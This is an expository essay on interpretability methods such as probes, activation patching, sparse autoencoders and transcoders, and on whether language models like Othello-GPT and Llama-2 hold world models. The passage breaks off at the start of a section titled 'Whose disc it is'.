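# Specialised circuits in language models as evidence for modular world models

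## Transformers, probes and circuits: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. The network acquires whatever it contains about chess, street maps or the anatomy of dogs through this training, not from rules written by engineers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, have found structures inside transformers that track the pieces on a game board, a position in a city, or an object in a picture. Some people take these findings as evidence that language models contain world models, meaning internal representations whose structure corresponds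 to a domain, and that specialised parts of the network make up those world models.

Researchers disagree about what prediction requires. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether language models memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations, or rely on internal representations of the process that generates the sequences. They studied a small case, a transformer that was given the moves of Othello games but never shown the board. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with records of chess games. Board games suit this work because the experimenter knows the true state of the board after every move and can search the network for a representation of it.

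### From tokens to logits

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In a network for game records, a token can stand for a move. The Othello network has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares start occupied). An embedding table converts each token into a vector, the initial state of the residual stream. This stream is a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues treat it as the backbone of the architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

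Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With x for the residual stream at one position, a layer performs two additions:

x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so what an early layer adds stays available to all later ones unless a component in between cancels it by adding its negative. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers. The Othello network has 8, with 8 heads in each and a residual stream of 512 numbers.

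Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, projects the residual stream at those positions, and takes the weighted sum. It then projects that sum and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that one pair of weight matrices determines where a head attends and another pair, nearly independently, determines what it copies from there. Induction heads are a standard example. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe an induction head processing the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", the head attends to the token that followed the first "cat" and raises the probability of "sat".

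The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then scales a fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Activations are all the numbers a network computes while processing an input, whether in the stream, a head or a neuron.

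After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Experimenters often measure the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are", because a gap of 1 always means that one token is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Every component only adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, so a logit is (apart from a normalisation step) a sum of contributions from single components. These include a direct contribution from the embedding, which skips all the layers and can already raise the logit of "Obama" after "Barack". Most methods for finding circuits use the fact that logits can be split up in this way.

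### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and in many cases the network appears to represent it as a direction in activation space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. In a linear representation like this, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The feature may be a complicated function of the input, since only the step from feature to vector has to be linear. The direction does not have to line up with any one coordinate.

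If directions had to stand at right angles, a vector of 512 numbers could hold 512 features and no more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks exceed that limit. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, and three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

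- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that only A is present, with strength 1, so that the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products gives a reading for that feature. The readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, which recovers the correct strengths exactly. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU A and B each have half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

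This corruption is called interference, and it explains why superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then restore artificial features. Purely linear networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions. Networks with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were dense, but packed in extra ones as the features became sparser. The best arrangement of three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to large language models. But superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which had long frustrated researchers.

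### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from activations by a weighted sum. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs, stores the activation vector x at one layer, and labels each stored vector with the true value of the property. Training then fits a matrix W with one row per possible value, so that

p = softmax(Wx)

gives high probability to the true value. The network under study stays fixed throughout; only W changes.

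Take one square of an Othello board, with three possible states relative to the player whose turn it is: "mine", "yours" and "empty". Let the activation have just two numbers, x = (1, 0.5), and suppose that training has produced the rows (2, 0) for "mine", (−2, 0) for "yours" and (0, 2) for "empty". The scores are then:

| State | Row of W | Score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
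| mine | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.72 |
| yours | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| empty | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |

The probe predicts "mine". If the square holds the player's own disc, the training loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. If the square is empty, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3, and the next training step shifts the rows so that vectors like this one score higher on "empty".

A probe for the full board consists of 64 of these classifiers, each with 512 weights per state. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted one probe per layer. They trained the probes on 3.5 million games, used 512 others to decide when to stop training, and tested on another 1,000 held-out games. Testing on held-out games matters because a probe with enough weights can fit chance patterns in its training data.

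A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. One baseline is a constant guess, such as calling every Othello square empty, which is right about half the time. Another is a network with random weights, since even a random network preserves some information about its input. Li and colleagues trained the same probes on such a network. They also used a nonlinear probe, which puts a small layer of ReLU units between the activation and the answer and so can do more computation itself. Probing is correlational, as Nanda and colleagues stress. The discussion of how to define a world model covers what a successful probe fails to show and how control tasks help to find out.

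### Changing an activation and comparing outputs

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations during a run, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy probe example, adding the "yours" row to the activation gives (1, 0.5) + (−2, 0) = (−1, 0.5), and the probe now assigns 0.72 to "yours". This change follows from the arithmetic and would happen in any network. The test is whether the remaining layers, run on the altered vector, now predict moves that are legal on a board where that one disc belongs to the other player.

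Nanda and colleagues did this at every layer, with the rule

x ← x + αd

where d is the direction for the desired state and α sets the size of the push. To remove a feature they subtracted its direction instead. Each of their 1,000 test cases paired a partial game with a target board that differed from the true one. If the target board allows N legal moves, the experimenters take the N moves with the highest predicted probability, count the wrong inclusions and the omissions, and compare the total with the errors that the same network makes, against the same target board, when nobody intervenes.

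Li and colleagues' earlier method was less direct. They used gradient descent to adjust the activation until the nonlinear probe's output matched the desired board. They repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last, because later layers otherwise bring in information from unedited activations.

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes or neutralises a component or feature. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Experimenters often prefer mean ablation because the later layers may never have received a zero there during training. If so, the damage from zero ablation reflects the unusual input as much as the loss of the component.

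### Finding a circuit

While probes and edits are used to study what activations contain and what effects those contents have, circuit analysis studies how the network gets from input to output. It treats the network as a graph in which the nodes are components (heads, neurons or features) and the edges carry information between them. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit relative to a specific task or dataset, as a sparse subgraph responsible for the model's behaviour on it.

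They score a candidate circuit in two ways. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit undergoes mean ablation:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Suppose a logit difference is 4 in the full model and 1 with every node ablated. If a circuit alone produces a difference of 3.7, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction calculated with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, so if the difference falls to 1.3, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They selected neurons on 300 sentence pairs per subtask, tested them on 40 others, and came close to both ideal scores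 with about 200 MLP neurons.

Activation patching finds candidate components by copying activations from one run of the model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model first processes "The capital of France is" and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then processes "The capital of Germany is", with one component's activation replaced by the stored value from the French prompt. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that path patching limits the swap to one route through the network to test the influence of one component on another.

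A separate run for every component is slow, and with edges in place of components it becomes slower still. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate. If a is an activation on the original input, a′ its value on the altered input and L the quantity of interest, then

estimated change in L = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

If patching would change an activation from 1 to 3, and L rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of their estimated effects and kept the top ones. On three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand, this recovered the known edges better overall than a method that patches edges one at a time.

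The estimate is rough, though. When Syed and colleagues compared it with true activation patching in a small model, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimated effects were on average about twice the real ones. The formula extends a straight line from one point, and the true curve often bends away from it. Where the curve is flat at the starting point, the formula instead underestimates the effect, and an important edge can score close to zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the gradient along a path between the two inputs. Syed and colleagues suggest using the faster estimate to discard most of the graph and exact patching to test what remains.

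### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

All of this presupposes a choice of nodes. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks each take part in many unrelated behaviours, and single neurons may be polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder offers a different unit. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features out of a large learned dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

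x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the encoder vector that determines how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty keeps most features at zero. Unlike a probe, which tests for a property the experimenter has chosen in advance, an autoencoder needs no labels and produces a dictionary of features that someone must then interpret, usually from the texts that activate them most.

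Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

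An autoencoder describes a state. It does not describe how an MLP turns one state into the next, and a feature after the MLP may depend on a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a transcoder, which has the same encoder-decoder form and the same sparsity penalty but a different target. It receives the MLP's input and must reproduce the MLP's output. The influence of an earlier feature on a later one, along the direct route through the residual stream, is then a simple product:

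influence = (activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor depends on the input, while the second is fixed once training ends and so describes a connection that holds on every input. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

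Transcoders come in two main forms. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Both forms can be large. The per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each, and training a transcoder can take billions of tokens.

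Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders. They first replace all the MLPs with the transcoder to make a "replacement model". In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. For a particular prompt, they then add the reconstruction errors back as extra nodes and fix the attention patterns at their original values, so that the outputs match exactly. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Each edge is weighted by how much one node adds to another. A full graph can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps those with the most influence on the output. By default, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about a fifth of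 the explained behaviour.

One of their examples is 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows separate, parallel paths. One handles the last digits, where features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed a feature for sums that end in 5. Others estimate the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92, and together the paths single out 95. The replacement model can match the original's outputs exactly and still work by a different mechanism, so the researchers test each graph by intervening in the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, though the same logic would give 92. The graphs also don't explain why an attention head attends where it does, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

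Whether circuit analysis needs learned dictionaries is now an open question. The 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement used raw neurons, which the field had largely given up on, yet it was about as compact as circuits built from autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that closely copy a single neuron. In late layers, these copies made up roughly half of all feature activity, and more in some models. Transcoders still did better on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Two competent teams may therefore use different nodes in their circuits for the same behaviour.

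### The argument in six premises

Millière and Buckner describe the goal of this research as a "modular view" of a trained network, in which a hierarchy of features and circuits processes information step by step. The inference to modular world models goes further and depends on the six premises below, any of which could fail. Probes provide evidence about the first premise, interventions about the second, and patching, ablation and attribution graphs about the third. The remaining three require comparisons between tasks, tests on inputs that are out of distribution (unlike the training data), and results from models that were not trained solely on one game.

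1. **Decodable.** A probe can recover the state of a domain, such as the board state in a game, from the model's activations.
2. **Used.** The model's output depends on that encoded state, so that a change to the state alters the output in the way the domain's rules predict.
3. **Computed by a circuit.** An identifiable, specialised circuit derives the state from the input.
4. **Modular.** The circuits for different domains are separable modules: one can damage or change any of them with little effect on the functions of the others.
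5. **Coherent.** What the activations encode is a coherent model of the domain, as opposed to a stock of heuristics, local rules that give the right answer in many cases without following from the domain's full rules.
6. **General.** All of this holds for large models generally, and it helps to explain what those models can do.

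## What would count as a world model inside a network

People who disagree about world models in language models often use the term in different senses. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, kept this emphasis on trying things out. Its world models predict the next state from the current state and a possible action. Engineers usually specify such a model as a separate component, so nobody has to search for it. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term in this stricter sense and expects that such models will need a new, non-generative architecture. By that standard, finding the current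 position of a game in a transformer's activations is not enough to show that the transformer has a world model.

Interpretability researchers usually require less of a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can help answer. At the bottom is a lookup table, which stores fixed answers to fixed questions. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell classes the geography found in language models as a map, and places their tracking of who is doing what in a story closer to an orrery. She knew of little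 evidence that they contain detailed simulators. On this scale, a representation of a board state is a map, because it shows only the current position.

### Two routes from the world to the model

Three of the researchers behind the Othello experiment tried to make the map sense exact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. It has six parts:

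- the world, W: a real living room with the robot in it
- the input, X: camera images, which an observation function α produces from the room
- the internal state, Z: activations partway through the network, which its first half, f₁, computes from the images
- the output, Y: motor commands, which the second half, f₂, computes from Z
- the model, M: the robot's position on a simplified floor plan
- the two functions that lead to M: φ, which goes there directly from the world, and g, which reads M from the internal state

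There are thus two routes from the living room to the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan. Alternatively, the camera takes a picture, the network turns it into activations, and the readout g turns those into a position. The network contains a world model if both routes arrive at the same point for every state w of the room:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Mathematicians say a diagram with this property commutes. In real networks the agreement is rarely exact, so the definition allows for approximate agreement. A network can therefore meet the definition while also relying on heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

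Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter fixes in advance. Otherwise the experimenter could apply any function to the activations and call the result M, and the diagram would commute by construction. Usually g is a linear function, which makes it a linear probe. Choosing a class for φ is harder, because nobody has a mathematical description of a world such as a living room. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use functions that a person can understand, and they concede that this class is vague.

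Even then, the diagram can commute for uninteresting reasons. The first is that the input may already contain the model. For example, a network that receives successive angles of a swinging pendulum may also encode its speed. The speed is roughly the difference between two successive angles, so a linear function of the input gives it too, and encoding it doesn't show that the network discovered a hidden variable. More generally, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens shows that for a system with n variables, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity normally contains a full copy of the system's state. A world model therefore counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could have read it from the input.

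The output can cause the same trouble. Anyone who trains a network to label reviews as positive or negative will find sentiment in its activations, because the task forces it to be there. An *emergent* world model is one that no simple function could read from the output. (Elsewhere "emergent" often means that an ability appears suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

A world model can be learned and emergent yet have no effect on the network's output. For example, the board might be readable from one half of the internal state while all later layers use only the other half. A *causal* world model has to predict some varying aspect of the output, which the experimenter tests by intervention. If the model's state determines the entire output, the model is *causally complete*. Causal completeness is realistic for a small network that does modular arithmetic, but Li, Viégas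 and Wattenberg think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

The last condition is a relaxation that allows *local* world models, which satisfy the diagram for only some states of the world. In their example, a language model was tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain, and its activations encoded the resulting situation. There was no evidence that this encoding explained anything when the text was about something else. They speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. On the modular view, we would also expect a set of local models, although two local models can still share most of their components.

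### A lookup table and a neuron

Tic-tac-toe allows only about 550,000 sequences of moves, so a program can store the resulting board for each one and never make a mistake. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, which is one reason they define a world model by what is inside a system and not by its accuracy. The program does not meet their conditions, because its output is the board and a board found inside it would therefore not be emergent. If the table stored legal moves instead, the only internal state would be the number of the matching row. A readout from row numbers to boards would need a separate entry for every row, so it would be a second lookup table, and it would fail on any row missing from its training data.

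The sentiment neuron is a much better example. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activation predicted the sentiment of a review as well as the best classifiers of the time. Here the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the model is the reviewer's sentiment, φ is a human labeller's judgement, and g reads off one neuron. Neither a single input character nor the probability of any one next character gives the sentiment, so the model is learned and emergent by the same simple standard. It is also causal, because the network wrote negative reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. It is far from causally complete, since sentiment alone rarely determines the next character. A later study questioned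 how much the neuron contributes to prediction, with results that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call unclear.

The definition is deliberately minimal, so even a single number for sentiment can count as a world model. It covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work, and therefore omits what Craik and LeCun consider the point of having a model. A network that reads a list of moves must in some way compute the new board after each one, but it need not be able to work out the effects of moves that nobody has made, compare them and choose. The definition also sets no condition on how one state leads to the next. A network could meet it on ordinary inputs and still update its state wrongly after an unusual sequence, which is one reason other researchers use behavioural tests based on finite automata.

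### What a probe can do by itself

Most evidence for the readout g comes from probes, and a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. Testing on held-out examples exposes a probe that has only memorised its training labels, which is easy when it reads thousands of numbers, but a probe that passes may still compute part of the answer itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how this could happen with Othello. A powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of the game during its own training, and calculate the board from the two, even though the network contained only the moves.

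Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. Their real task was to read a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the words one by one. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

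selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

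Selectivity can also show a difference between a trained network and a random baseline that accuracy barely registers. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's input vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network depended much more on recognising individual words, whose identities random weights preserve well.

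The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a complicated probe directly and does not require tuning the probe's size. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on the control task and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper suggests that accuracy on random labels does not necessarily depend on the probe alone, because some activations make it easier than others to learn an arbitrary label for each word. Nonetheless, a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy.

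### The map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a world model in the literal sense of a map. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and stored the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then used a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the stored activations. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. On held-out places, R² rose from 0.88 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 0.91 for the one with 70 billion. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. The same method recovered the year in which historical figures died (0.84 in the largest model) but did poorly on places within New York City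 (0.36).

Control tasks would not settle what this means. A probe trained on random coordinates would be useless on places it had never seen, so selectivity would be high regardless of where the information about the real coordinates came from. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves worried that a model might represent only which country each place is in, with no geometry. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every place near the middle of the right country.

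To test whether the geometry belongs to the model, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The predictions for a missing country tended to lie in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geometry belongs to the model, and they claim to have found "basic ingredients" of a world model, not a dynamic causal one.

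Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that this geography is learned in their sense, because simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how rough. He repeated the probing with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word appears with. No network processes the place name; its vector is just the average of its words' vectors. He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name. On the places for which all these vectors exist, the results were:

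| Source of the vector | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

So about half the variation is available without processing the name, and more than three quarters is available given the right article. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. In word-embedding models, simple correlations between words are enough to produce curved, map-like sheets from which a linear probe can easily decode coordinates. Larger language models show similar shapes.

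Barenholtz predicted places' coordinates more accurately from a later layer of Llama-2 than from its input embeddings averaged over each name. R² was 0.88 for both latitude and longitude at the later layer, against 0.53 and 0.60 for the embeddings. But most of the gain comes from assigning places to the right country. Predicting that every place is at its country's average location would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. When he left out an entire continent, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average.

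The "learned" condition is therefore met only in part. The later layers contain a much better map than the input does, but the improvement looks more like knowledge of which country a place is in than finer geometry. Barenholtz's comparison is limited because the article vectors come with the place already identified, whereas a transformer has to infer it from the name, and because he tested nothing larger than the 7-billion-parameter model. It also leaves open whether the model uses its map.

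### Correspondence and exploitation

Some philosophers explain what an internal state represents by structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states preserve relations among things in the world. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, where each place cell is most active in one location and the cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. Artiga (2026) explains that defenders of this view consider such a structure different in kind from a detector, which only signals that something is present. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models have such structures, partly because the relations among the models' representations of colour terms resemble those among the colours people see.

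However, with enough internal states and a free choice of relations among them, one can find a correspondence to almost anything. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, therefore argues that a correspondence helps to determine what a system represents only if the system can use it. In one of his hypothetical examples, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to mirror some relation in the environment. The match is irrelevant because nothing in the brain responds to hue. Morgan (2014), in *Representations gone mental*, also objects that structural representations occur in plants, so even a genuine one is no sign of a mind. That objection matters less here, since a world model in the map sense does not have to be mental.

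Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two requirements. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the relations between internal states, not only to each state separately. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who extracted the vector that a language model adds when it moves from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Some models therefore appear to compute with at least one relation between vectors. This result alone does not show that they compute with other relations, such as distance. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, notes more generally that a medium can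 vary in ways that the system's operations are not sensitive to.

The second requirement, success relevance, goes beyond the causal condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The system must do better at its task *because* its internal structure matches the world. One objection applies to any model trained only on text. Its task is to predict words, so its structure may help because it matches the statistics of words, which happen to resemble the world. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model that also went on writing "Warsaw" would still predict text well, even though it would be wrong about the capital.

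Williams replies that the applicable standard depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining rewards probable words, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers. A purely pretrained model could still use real geography as an intermediate step towards probable text, so its task alone does not determine what it represents. The version in *Mind & Language* therefore allows that models may represent the real world, provided that researchers rule out more deflationary readings.

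Williams proposes an experiment that could show whether a model relies on the structure of the world or on word statistics. The two sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often near "Sydney" than near "Canberra", though Canberra is the capital. An experimenter could shift a model's activations towards one structure or the other and see which shift improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 with two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to locate cities' true coordinates in the activations. Shifting the activations away from a city's coordinates made the models clearly worse at identifying its country, while shifting them closer helped only a little. But the study did not test the corresponding shifts for word statistics, so the damage could have come from disrupting either structure.

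## Board positions in models trained on Othello and chess records

Board games are a better test than place names of whether a model uses the information a probe can read from it. If an experimenter changes the network's internal representation of one piece, the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal. Place names are a poor test because word statistics and real geography mostly agree.

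In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the same player. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and a move can flip discs several squares away. The record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed discs, not the colours or the flips.

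### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on records of Othello games. One version was trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for validation. Another was trained on 20 million synthetic games made up of random legal moves. The researchers then tested each version on unseen games, checking at every step whether its most probable next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

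Memorised games can't explain the model's ability to make legal moves. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another version of the model on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. In test games whose move sequences were new to it, this version still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some of the positions in those games may have been familiar, since different sequences can lead to the same board.

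Li and colleagues used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. In the synthetic version, the linear probe's error did not fall below 20% at any layer, compared with about 27% at best for an untrained network. The nonlinear probe did far better, with an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer, against 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. In the championship version, its error never fell below 9.4%. The high error on the untrained network shows that the nonlinear probe can't recover the board from just any encoding of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

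To find out whether the network uses this representation, they changed one disc at a time by adjusting the activations from the fourth layer onwards until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot, and counted wrong and missing moves:

| Positions | Errors without intervention | Errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
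| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

An average of 0.12 is about one mistake in every eight cases. The unreachable positions are the harder test because nothing like them occurs in the training data. If the edit worked only by making the activations resemble those from another familiar game, it should have failed on these positions.

Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which discs matter for a given move, altering each square in turn and recording how far the move's probability fell. In the model trained on synthetic games, the largest drops came almost entirely from the squares that make the move legal. The model trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as one might expect if it had learned to imitate strategy.

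### Whose disc it is

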